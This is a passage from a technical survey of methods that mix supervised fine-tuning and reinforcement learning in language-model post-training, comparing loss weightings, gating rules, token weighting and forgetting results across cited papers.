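Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, take the opposite approach to separate buffers. Their system, published in October, puts ordinary text, worked solutions and rollouts in the same buffer and trains on them all with one loss. Token $t$ of entry $j$ has a weight $w_{j,t}$, and the model gives that token a probability $q_{j,t}$ based on the tokens before it. The loss for a batch $B$ is

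$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T_B}\sum_{j\in B}\sum_{t}w_{j,t}\log q_{j,t}$$

where $T_B$ is the number of tokens in the batch, not counting questions. The kinds of data differ only in their weights.

| Entry | Weight on the question | Weight on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | No question | 1 |
| Demonstration | 0 | 1 |
| Correct rollout | 0 | $1/\hat p$ |
| Wrong rollout | 0 | 0 |

Here $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers in the rollout's group. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, it has a weight of 8, and if four are correct, each has a weight of 2, so every question with at least one correct rollout has the same total weight.

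This works because the system uses a different kind of RL from GRPO. It maximises the logarithm of the pass rate $p$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta^+}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta^+$ is the model's distribution over its correct answers. The right-hand side is the direction of an SFT update on the model's own correct answers, so the trainer can handle a correct rollout exactly like a demonstration. It needs no probability ratio and no record of who wrote the text. In exchange, wrong answers have no negative weight, so nothing pushes them down directly. Age doesn't stop mattering either. One part of the system generates rollouts with a recent copy of the model while another part trains, and the trainer learns to imitate that copy's successes, which may differ from those of the current model.

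In the main experiment, Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch and then taught it logic puzzles. A program wrote the worked solutions, which covered only some types of clue, while the RL puzzles combined the clues in new ways. The sequential runs followed the usual order of ordinary text, worked solutions, then RL. The mixed runs included the solutions in the last part of the ordinary text and again during RL. The best mixed runs finished with higher accuracy than the best sequential ones, including on puzzles larger than any in training. Before RL began, the reference sequential model had been ahead on the basic puzzles, so early accuracy was a poor guide to the final result. However, the researchers tried many more mixed configurations than sequential ones, which gave the mixed approach more chances to produce a high score. At intermediate computing budgets,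 the sequential runs were more accurate.

Another experiment trained a 0.76-billion-parameter model with RL on mathematics, using up to 5% mixed text. Accuracy in mathematics hardly changed. The model became better at predicting held-out text of the same kind as the mixed text, while the sequential version became worse. However, the model's coding accuracy fell as the share of mixed text rose. Stopping the mixed text halfway through RL recovered some of the coding accuracy but made predictions on the held-out text worse.

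Song and colleagues also tested whether the shared loss itself helps. They kept the same examples but averaged the loss separately for solutions and rollouts, then added the two averages with a fixed coefficient. The shared loss did best on the basic puzzles and on the largest ones, while separate losses often did better on those in between. The best coefficient varied across configurations, so separate losses take more tuning. With a shared loss, the balance between solutions and rollouts depends on their token counts, so if rollouts double in length during training, the solutions' relative influence halves.

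These experiments don't test ReLIFT's central idea in a shared buffer, because the added text was a general sample rather than solutions to questions the model had just failed. A group with no correct answers has zero weight here too. The system could hold a demonstration for such a question without changing its loss, but it would still need a rule like ReLIFT's to decide when to add one.

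## How much should hard and easy examples count?

ReLIFT uses demonstrations only for questions on which all eight rollouts fail, which is an extreme way of weighting examples by difficulty. Ordinary training objectives also weight examples by difficulty, but less visibly, because the size of an update depends on how often the model already succeeds.

### The weights built into each objective

Suppose a question has one correct answer, which the model gives with probability $p$. If $z$ is the raw score behind that probability, called a logit, then

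$$p=\frac{e^z}{e^z+C}$$

where $C$ is the total for all the other answers. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p)$$

Plain RL maximises the expected reward, which here is $p$, so it pushes the logit up with strength $p(1-p)$. Maximising $\log p$ instead divides this push by $p$, leaving $1-p$. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so its push is also $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This agrees with Bay and Yearick's result that a GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards.

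| Objective | Push on the logit | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $p(1-p)$ | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.048 |
| GRPO | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Log-likelihood | $1-p$ | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Plain RL pushes about 25 times harder on a question the model solves half the time than on one it solves 1% of the time. GRPO reduces that ratio to five, while log-likelihood pushes twice as hard on the harder question. On the easiest question, GRPO pushes more than four times as hard as log-likelihood.

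These figures assume unlimited rollouts. With eight, the trainer sees only how many were correct. Under all three objectives the update is then the average gradient over the correct rollouts minus the average over the wrong ones, times a multiplier:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Expected reward | GRPO | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
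| 7 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A different weighting can greatly increase the effect of a single success, but it can't produce an update for a question with no successful attempts. Such a question still needs a demonstration, a partial reward or more sampling.

### Maximum likelihood with rollouts

The log-likelihood multipliers come from MaxRL, a method that Tajwar and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. They start from the fact that the logarithm of the pass rate is a sum over all possible numbers of attempts:

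$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Plain RL keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms matter most on hard questions, where the model needs many attempts to succeed once. Tajwar and colleagues prove that averaging the gradient over only the successful rollouts, instead of dividing by the total number of rollouts, $N$, gives an unbiased estimate of the first $N$ terms. In practice, they also subtract the group's average reward and skip groups with no success, which leaves $N-1$ terms.

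Adding rollouts only makes the estimate less noisy in plain RL, but in MaxRL it also moves the objective closer to log-likelihood. For a question with a 1% pass rate, the average push is 0.07 with eight rollouts and 0.71 with 128, and it approaches 0.99 as the number of rollouts grows. Song and colleagues' single-buffer system also uses the logarithm of the pass rate. *RL2ML* (2026) builds on MaxRL and keeps the exact match between the objective and what a finite number of rollouts can estimate.

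Image classification provides the clearest check because exact maximum likelihood there is ordinary cross-entropy training. With enough rollouts, MaxRL closely followed cross-entropy, while plain RL made little progress from its low starting accuracy. Both RL methods used the same kind of reward, so the difference came from how they weighted examples.

On language models, MaxRL's emphasis on hard questions hurt performance early in training but helped later. Tajwar and colleagues trained a model with 360 million parameters on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs. GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook it after about 30. GRPO's pass@k fell well below the original model's, while MaxRL's stayed above it for much of training. In larger runs on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO in seven of eight comparisons.

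The sharpening that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come partly from GRPO's weighting rather than from RL in general. Tajwar and colleagues suspect the relatively large weight that GRPO gives very easy questions, but they haven't tested this.

### Switching losses when rollouts fail

MaxRL changes how much a success counts. Several other methods decide when to use a demonstration instead. SuperRL, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SuperRL*, has a gate that is either on or off for each question:

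$$\mathcal{L}=(1-c)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}},\qquad c=\begin{cases}1&\text{if any rollout earns a reward}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is ReLIFT's rule for choosing examples, used for the same reason but without the buffer, so the model trains on the demonstration immediately. HPT, from Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, adds an adjustable threshold $\gamma$. If $P$ is the share of correct rollouts, the loss is

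$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}&\text{if }P\le\gamma\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}&\text{if }P>\gamma\end{cases}$$

A small change in the threshold $\gamma$ has a large effect. With eight rollouts, a question with a pass rate of 1/8 goes to SFT 34% of the time when $\gamma$ is 0, 74% when it is 1/8 and 93% when it is 2/8. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Lv and colleagues averaged 41.9 on six mathematics benchmarks with $\gamma=0$, 38.7 with 1/8 and 39.0 with 2/8. They used 2/8 for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, so the best threshold probably depends on the model.

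Without a buffer, raising the threshold changes both which questions receive SFT and how much SFT the model gets. In ReLIFT's experiments, a larger buffer offset most of the harm from a looser threshold, so HPT's lower scores may come from too much SFT rather than the slightly easier questions.

Liu and colleagues compared SuperRL's original gate with a stricter gate, which uses RL only when some rollout beats a baseline, and with a smooth mixture of the SFT and RL losses. They trained each version on six datasets and tested it on seven benchmarks. The paper's text says the original gate matched or beat the stricter one in 28 of 42 comparisons, but the accuracies it lists give 23. Seven of those 23 come from one training set on which the stricter gate failed badly, scoring 14.3 on GSM8K against the original gate's 73.7. On the other five training sets, the stricter gate won 19 of 35 comparisons.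 The original gate therefore looks more dependable than the stricter one, but not generally more accurate. The smooth mixture lost to the original gate in most comparisons.

*Bridging SFT and RL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents DYPO, which also routes questions by their rollouts. It discards questions whose rollouts all succeed, uses SFT for those whose rollouts all fail, and uses RL for the rest. For SFT, it picks a solution at random from several teachers. The experiments used two, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. Zhu and colleagues argue that if the teachers' peculiarities are independent of one another, using $m$ teachers divides the squared error from those peculiarities by $m$. Errors that all the teachers share remain. Two language models trained on similar text probably share many habits, so a second teacher may help less than the formula implies.

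For questions with mixed results, DYPO adds a second loss to GRPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAL}}=-\log S\big(\beta\,d\big),\qquad d=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

Here $y^+$ is a successful rollout, $y^-$ a failed one, and $S$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss widens the gap between successes and failures, and its gradient fades once the gap is large. Zhu and colleagues prove that combining this loss with GRPO gives a less noisy gradient than GRPO alone. But part of that reduction comes only from scaling. As the added loss fades, the combined gradient becomes the GRPO gradient multiplied by a number below 1, which shrinks the useful signal as much as the noise.

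### Setting the balance for the whole model

The gates treat each question separately. SRFT, from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, instead adjusts the balance using the model's entropy $H$, and trains on demonstrations and rollouts together:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-H}\,\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}^{\text{demo}}+\tfrac{1}{10}e^{H}\,\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)]+\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)]$$

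The first term is SFT on demonstrations, and the second applies an RL loss to the same demonstrations. The last two make correct rollouts more likely and wrong ones less likely. The method treats the two entropy weights as constants when it computes the gradient.

When entropy is high, Fu and colleagues lower the SFT weight to avoid disrupting a model that is already uncertain, and they raise the weight on correct rollouts. When entropy is low, they reduce the weight on correct rollouts, which limits how deterministic the model becomes from training on its own successes. Raising the entropy $H$ from 0.17 to 1.39 lowers the SFT weight from 0.42 to 0.125 and raises the weight on correct rollouts from 0.12 to 0.4.

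Fixing the SFT weight at 1 lowered SRFT's average score from 59.1 to 55.1, and fixing the other weight at 1 lowered it to 56.2. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that the weights should adapt. But the SFT weight in SRFT never exceeds 0.5, so fixing it at 1 at least doubled it, and the other weight reaches 1 only at an entropy of 2.3. Without a comparison against smaller fixed weights, the experiment can't separate the benefit of adapting the weights from the benefit of keeping them small.

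CHORD, developed at Alibaba by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, has a single coefficient $\mu$:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

A sequential pipeline corresponds to $\mu=1$ followed by $\mu=0$, and interleaving corresponds to switching $\mu$ back and forth. In one version of CHORD, $\mu$ declines from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, so the model imitates first and then relies more on its own attempts. This schedule worked better than any fixed value tested. Fixed values of 0.1 and 0.5 did worse than 0.02, which was little better than RL alone. Lowering $\mu$ as rewards rose also worked, but it needed a lot of tuning.

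GAC, from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, replaces CHORD's schedule with an estimate of how noisy the two gradients are:

$$\mu^*=\frac{\alpha\,\Delta^2+\sigma_r^2}{\Delta^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2}$$

Here $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the noise in the RL and SFT gradients, $\Delta^2$ is how much the two gradients differ, and $\alpha$ is the preferred share of SFT. If the gradients are similar, the noisier one gets less weight. If they differ greatly, $\mu^*$ approaches $\alpha$. Computing these quantities exactly would take a lot of compute, so GAC estimates them from the spread of the advantages, the spread of the SFT losses and the differences between the two methods' token weights. The estimates correlate with the true values at 0.82, 0.76 and 0.84.

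GAC then smooths $\mu^*$, averages it with a preset schedule and limits each change to 0.01 per step. The estimate alone improved accuracy by 3.7 points over a fixed $\mu$. Removing the limit from the complete system lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and removing the smoothing lowered it by 1.8. Hu and colleagues ran their main experiments with three random seeds, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

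GAC's noise estimate would lead to less SFT for a model that fails almost everything, because a gradient of zero has no noise. With GRPO's usual normalisation, advantages have a variance of 1 in a mixed group and 0 in a unanimous one, so the spread of advantages is the share of mixed groups in the batch. With $\alpha=0.3$, $\Delta^2=1$ and $\sigma_s^2=0.25$, $\mu^*$ is 0.56 if 90% of groups are mixed, but 0.30 if only 10% are. The preset schedule limits this effect and could also be paired with a gate for failed questions.

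### One rare token

All the coefficients so far apply to a whole question or a whole batch, but some tokens within a demonstration may matter far more than others. For example, a counting problem might be very hard to solve directly but easy if one counts the opposite cases and subtracts them from the total. The model almost always starts with a direct count, so when a 100-token demonstration turns to the opposite cases, the model might give the next token a probability of 0.01. It might give 19 of the other tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the remaining 80 a probability of 0.95 each.

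SFT's push, $1-q$ for a token with probability $q$, is strongest on the rare token. CHORD's second version multiplies the SFT loss on each token by

$$\phi=q(1-q)$$

which makes the push $q(1-q)^2$. This falls to zero for tokens the model already expects and for tokens it considers almost impossible. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight after seeing problems with two simpler options. Without any token weight, demonstrations made entropy rise sharply, a sign that they were disrupting the model's habits. Weighting each token by $q$ had the opposite effect. It mainly reinforced tokens the model already favoured, and entropy collapsed.

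LUFFY, by Yan and co-workers, treats a demonstration as an extra rollout. The second term of SRFT, by Fu and colleagues, uses a similar step. If all eight of the model's own attempts fail, a correct demonstration gets an advantage of +2.83, just as a replayed success would. The advantage falls to 0.89 if four attempts succeed and to zero if all eight do. LUFFY therefore gives demonstrations more weight on harder problems without needing a separate gate.

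Setting the missing denominator of GRPO's probability ratio to 1 leaves the current probability $q$, whose push on the logit is $q(1-q)$, so rare tokens hardly count. LUFFY replaces $q$ with a shaping function:

$$f(q)=\frac{q}{q+\lambda},\qquad \frac{df}{dz}=\frac{\lambda\,q(1-q)}{(q+\lambda)^2}$$

This multiplies the push by about $1/\lambda$ for very rare tokens and reduces it for common ones. The table uses $\lambda=0.1$ as an illustration and omits any factor that applies equally to the whole demonstration.

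| | SFT | Extra rollout, no shaping | LUFFY | CHORD's token weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push at $q=0.01$ | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.082 | 0.0098 |
| Push at $q=0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
| Push at $q=0.95$ | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.0043 | 0.0024 |
| Rare token's share of the total | 6.8% | 0.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% |

LUFFY gives more weight to the token that introduces the new method, while CHORD gives it less. If we consider only that token and assume equal coefficients and small steps, CHORD would need about twenty times as many steps as SFT to raise the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5. RL might not compensate for this slower learning, because at a probability of 0.01 only one in a hundred rollouts that reached this point would use the new method.

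CHORD's weight would be the better choice if the rare token were only a habit of the teacher's, such as opening with an unusual word. These formulas depend only on the token's probability, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

CHORD's results show how much suppressing such habits can help. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's solutions, once with the declining $\mu$ and once with a fixed $\mu$ of 0.1 and the token weight. The two versions scored about the same on mathematics (60.8 and 62.5 on AMC, for example). On MMLU-Pro, the version with the token weight scored 56.2, the version without it 43.3, and RL alone 45.8. The version with the token weight averaged 2,444 tokens per answer on mathematics problems, while the version without it averaged 6,081, almost as many as R1.

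Lv and colleagues found the opposite in HPT. When they replaced its SFT loss with LUFFY's loss for demonstrations, the average fell from 41.9 to 38.1, and a mixture of the two reached 40.3. Both results can be right, because the methods use demonstrations differently. HPT shows them only for questions the model has just failed, so a rare token is more likely to be the step the model was missing. CHORD draws them from a separate set without checking whether the model needs them, and it starts from a model that already has its own style.

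### A fixed target for each answer

Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization (CBPO) avoids a separate weight for SFT. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), who introduced it in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, give every stored answer a target probability, whether it came from a teacher or the model. The loss is the squared distance from that target on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ell=\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log T\big)^2,\qquad T=\frac{e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{\hat Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

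The target $T$ comes from the same formula for idealised RL that Wu and colleagues analysed. $\hat Z(x)$ measures how easy the question was for the original model, based on 24 sampled answers per question in the main experiments. It stays fixed during training, so CBPO doesn't account for hard questions becoming easy.

If rewards are 1 or 0 and $e^{1/\beta}$ is 99, a correct answer should become 50 times as likely when the question's pass rate is 1%. At a pass rate of 50% the factor is about 2, and at 95% it is 1.05. Hard questions therefore produce the largest corrections, but each correction stops when the answer reaches its target probability.

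CBPO can also learn from a demonstration when the original model failed every time. In that case, $\hat Z$ is 1, and the demonstration's target probability is 99 times its original probability, whereas SFT would keep raising the probability toward 1. CBPO's limit keeps the model from copying the teacher too closely, but it could be too strict for an unfamiliar solution. For example, a demonstration with an original probability of $2^{-200}$ would have a target of only about $6\times10^{-59}$. A smaller $\beta$ would raise the limit.

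In an experiment on stored data, keeping old rollouts in the buffer improved CBPO's average accuracy by 1.87 points and pass@32 by 3.72. This result supports reusing rollouts under a fixed target, but the experiment didn't test whether the weighting of hard questions is right.

### When hard questions are bad questions

A question with a low pass rate may be hard, or its recorded answer may be wrong. Suppose 5% of the questions in a training set have wrong recorded answers, and the model happens to give those answers 1% of the time. The table shows what share of the total push toward answers graded correct would come from these faulty questions as the model improves on the rest.

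| Objective | Sound questions at 50% | Sound questions at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| MaxRL, 16 rollouts | 1.4% | 13% |
| Exact log-likelihood | 9.4% | 51% |

With exact log-likelihood, the faulty questions would account for half of the training signal by the end of training. Using sixteen rollouts reduces this problem because usually none of them succeeds on a faulty question, so MaxRL skips it. Adding rollouts would help the model learn from hard questions but would also make it more sensitive to wrong labels.

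A gate's weakness is that it keeps sending unsolvable or mislabelled questions to SFT, because all eight rollouts usually fail on them every time. ReLIFT's check on final answers removes many of these cases, because a sound demonstration won't match a wrong label, but it can't remove a demonstration that reaches the wrong label through bad reasoning. In HPT's runs, the share of SFT fell as the model improved but levelled off above zero. Some of the questions still going to SFT may just have been very hard, but a developer would need to inspect them to know. Limiting how many times a run can show the same demonstration would also be sensible.

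Very hard questions can also do harm, even when they are sound. Liu and colleagues trained a model with SuperRL on LIMO, a set of 817 difficult problems. Its average score during training was 0.688, compared with 0.500 for a model trained with RL alone. In testing, however, the SuperRL model scored lower than the RL model, both on LIMO (37.0 against 44.1) and on the easier Metamath problems (66.4 against 76.7). The higher training score and lower test scores suggest that the SuperRL model memorised some of the demonstrations.

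Too little SFT can also hurt performance. On HiTab, a set of questions about tables, SuperRL scored 18.5 and RL alone scored 30.0. Liu and colleagues think the gate switched to RL too soon, since one lucky success in a group is enough to withhold the demonstration. With eight rollouts, a question that the model answers correctly only 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success.

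## What happens to tasks the model had already mastered?

When an SFT step damages something the model had already learned, RL reliably repairs it only if the training questions cover it. Most experiments on forgetting, however, measure abilities outside the training set.

### Staying close to the starting model

In the comparison where Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL forgets less than SFT, they trained models to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions and call software tools. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers. For each task, they trained many models with different settings and compared the SFT and RL models with the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. In the language experiments, the learning rates they tried for SFT and RL overlapped, so a much higher rate can't explain SFT's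 greater forgetting, though it might in the general-benchmark results of Bansal and colleagues.

Either RL's use of the model's own text or its downward push on wrong answers could be what protects old abilities. Lai and co-workers had credited the wrong answers. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with four objectives:

| Objective | Source of the text | Pushes wrong answers down |
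|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | The model itself | No |
| Ordinary SFT | Another model | No |
| SimPO, which contrasts right and wrong answers | Other models | Yes |

The two objectives that used the model's own text caused little forgetting and gave similar results. SimPO caused roughly as much forgetting as ordinary SFT. So on this task, using the model's own text protected against forgetting, and the negative examples made little difference.

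The researchers then built a small test in which they could calculate the best possible training data exactly. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. They measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence from the original network on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with only 34% to 58% for three measures of how far the weights had moved. SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the labels were drawn from the always-correct distribution closest to the network's original one.

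To see what "closest" means here, suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The closest distribution that is always correct keeps the 3:1 ratio between the two correct answers, at 0.75 and 0.25, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.92. Training on demonstrations that contain only one of the correct answers also makes the model always correct, but the divergence is 1.20 if they contain the more common answer and 2.30 if they contain the rarer one.

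Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct solution nearest to the starting model. Each update amounts to sampling from the model, keeping the correct answers and moving toward them. The distribution of kept answers is the closest always-correct distribution to the current model. The proof requires a family of models with a simple geometry that neural networks don't generally have, so it explains a tendency in language models but doesn't guarantee it.

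The same mathematics also limits how much protection to expect on hard questions. If the pass rate is $p$, the smallest possible divergence of an always-correct model from the original is $-\log p$, which is 0.69 at a pass rate of one half, 4.6 at 1% and 13.8 at one in a million. RL may therefore stay close to the original model partly because it learns mostly from questions that require only a small change. On the questions that an interleaved run trains with SFT, any successful method has to move the model a long way, although a demonstration in an unfamiliar style will move it further than necessary.

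The link between divergence and forgetting was weaker in language models than in the digit test. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a shift on the new task should disturb old ones, or whether the relation holds for the largest models. SFT on the chemistry questions had the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old ones at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Protecting the weights that RL changed

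*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) approaches forgetting through the model's weights rather than its answers. It introduces MIFO, a version of ReLIFT with two additions meant to stop SFT from overwriting what the model learned through RL.

In an experiment on cancelling updates, researchers trained one model with SFT and another with RL, using the same learning rate and amount of data. They then reset a random half of each model's parameters to their values before training. The RL model's average over six reasoning tests fell by 5.6 points, from 35.5 to 29.9, while the SFT model's fell by only 0.9, from 29.3 to 28.4. Discarding a random half of the gradient at every training step had a similar effect, lowering the RL model's average by 4.2 points and the SFT model's by 0.7. SFT seems to change many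 more weights than it needs to, so a developer could hold some of them fixed with little loss in performance.

Yuan and colleagues also found that SFT moved the weights much further than RL in every layer, and they argue that this is how SFT erases what the model learned through RL. But they list a learning rate for SFT ten times that for RL, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Their argument also fits poorly with the digit experiment, where how far the weights moved only weakly predicted forgetting.

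MIFO fills its buffer much as ReLIFT does, but it adds a question if at most one of eight rollouts is correct, whereas ReLIFT adds one only if every rollout fails. MIFO computes the SFT loss only on the 20% of tokens in each demonstration where the model's entropy is highest, to avoid training on places where the model already predicts the next token confidently.

The other addition is a freezing rule. After the $i$-th RL phase, each named block of parameters $j$, such as one layer's weight matrix, gets a score:

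$$C_i^j=\tfrac{1}{2}\,C_{i-1}^j+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\theta^j_{\text{end},i}-\theta^j_{\text{start},i}\big\|$$

The last term is the distance the block moved during that phase. The highest-scoring half of the blocks stay frozen during the next SFT phase, and the scores of the others reset to zero. All blocks are free again when RL resumes. A block that moved by 4 in the first RL phase and not at all in the second would have a score of 1 after the second. That is still higher than the score of a block that moved only in the second phase, by 1, which would be 0.5.

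Yuan and colleagues tested each addition on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro.

| Version | Average score | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 15.0 | 4,043 |
| Plain interleaving | 34.0 | 4,421 |
| With token selection | 39.2 | 3,246 |
| With freezing | 38.4 | 4,490 |
| With both (MIFO) | 40.0 | 2,518 |

Either addition alone gives most of the gain, so the two probably do much the same thing. Carrying scores over from earlier phases makes little difference, since a version that ranks the blocks only by the latest RL phase reached 39.8. On the 7B model, MIFO scored 54.3 and ReLIFT scored 50.6.

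It is less clear that the gain comes from reduced forgetting. Yuan and colleagues measure only final accuracy, not whether the model can still solve questions after an SFT phase that it had solved before. Their row for plain interleaving has the same scores as their row for ReLIFT, so it may also differ from the other rows in its buffer threshold and other settings. Freezing randomly chosen blocks in the full method would show whether it matters that RL had changed the frozen blocks. In a separate test with SFT alone, cancelling the changes to the weights RL had moved most hurt performance about as much as cancelling random changes. Both additions also limit how much SFT changes the model, and the ReLIFT experiments had shown that less SFT can work better than more. A lower learning rate might produce some of the same gain, although Yuan and colleagues expect that the model would also learn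 less from the demonstrations.

Selecting tokens by entropy can leave out tokens the model needs to learn, because a model can be confidently wrong. In the counting problem from the discussion of token weights, the model gives a probability of only 0.01 to the token where the demonstration turns to the opposite cases. If nearly all the remaining probability is on one alternative, the entropy there is about 0.06, lower than at any other token in the example. MIFO would therefore leave out the token that introduces the new method.

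### Two theorems about the order of training

In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) claim that the obstacle is more basic, because whichever stage runs second undoes part of what the first achieved. They prove that RL after SFT raises the SFT loss, and that SFT after RL lowers the reward. Both proofs are short, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

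The theorem about RL after SFT assumes that the SFT stage has matched its data exactly, so the model gives every answer the same probability it has in the data. The SFT loss is then at its minimum, and RL raises it by the KL divergence between the model before RL and the model after it. Any other change in the model's distribution would raise the loss in the same way, whether or not the model forgot anything.

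The loss can rise while the model gets better. Suppose 90% of the demonstrations for a question are correct and 10% are wrong. A model that matches these proportions is right 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.33 per answer. If RL raises its accuracy to 99%, the loss rises to 0.47, because the model now gives wrong answers only 1% probability when they make up 10% of the demonstrations. By the theorem's measure, the model has lost some of what SFT taught it, even though users now get more correct answers.

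For SFT after RL, the theorem assumes that RL has reached a peak of the reward, and that moving away from the peak lowers the reward by at least a fixed amount per unit of KL divergence. It also assumes that SFT moves the model by at least some minimum amount. Multiplying these two minimums gives a lower bound on the drop in reward. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about the peak, which fails in two common situations.

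If a question has two correct answers, a model can shift from giving them equally often to giving one of them 90% of the time. This shift has a KL divergence of 0.37 but doesn't change the reward. ReLIFT sends questions the model always fails to SFT. The reward on these questions is already as low as possible, so a useful demonstration can only raise it. An interleaved run also switches to SFT long before RL has reached any peak.

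In a small experiment, Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, using 10,657 labelled examples from CoLA. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss jumped and ended higher than the untrained model's. When SFT followed RL, the reward dropped sharply, and accuracy ended at about 67%, compared with about 69% before any training. The researchers searched each output for the label, so a change of format doesn't explain the drop.

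That result is a real loss on the task, but an odd one, because two passes of SFT over correct labels left the model slightly worse at that same task. Roughly 70% of CoLA's sentences are grammatical, so a model that labeled every sentence grammatical would have done at least as well as this one did before or after SFT. Something may have gone wrong in this particular SFT run, and the figures only weakly support a general rule.

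### SFT as the last stage

The evidence that the order of training matters is stronger. Before designing SRFT, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with supervised fine-tuning alone, with reinforcement learning alone, and with both in each order. They averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| SFT | 47.3 |
| RL | 49.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 52.5 |
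| RL, then SFT | 37.4 |
| RL, then SFT with a KL constraint | 38.3 |

Adding SFT after RL lowered performance by 12 points, and on two of the five benchmarks the final model did worse than the untrained one. A penalty during SFT for moving away from the RL model recovered less than a point.

SFT after RL scored ten points below the 47.3 that SFT reaches from the original model. If SFT had merely erased the effect of RL, the two scores should have been close, so overwriting doesn't fully explain the result. Fu and colleagues suggest that RL had made the model less able to learn. After RL, the model's entropy was very low. When SFT began, entropy shot up and accuracy fell. Entropy then declined slowly and levelled off after about 90 steps. In the original model, SFT caused only a brief rise in entropy before a steady decline. Fu and colleagues didn't test whether a longer SFT stage or a different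 learning rate would have closed the gap.

The same problem is milder in the opposite order. When RL followed 350 steps of SFT, accuracy dipped at first and then recovered.

An interleaved run repeats the harmful order of RL followed by SFT many times, but its SFT phases are short, so the model never goes long without a reward. Fu's results are a good reason to end such a run with RL.

### What RL can repair

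*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) examines how far RL can reverse the damage from too much SFT. The task is a card game in which the player combines four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test, so a model that has learned only the training rule will fail that test.

| Accuracy on the changed rule | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
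|---|---|---|
| Best point during SFT | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| End of SFT | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| After RL | 15.4% | 19.7% |

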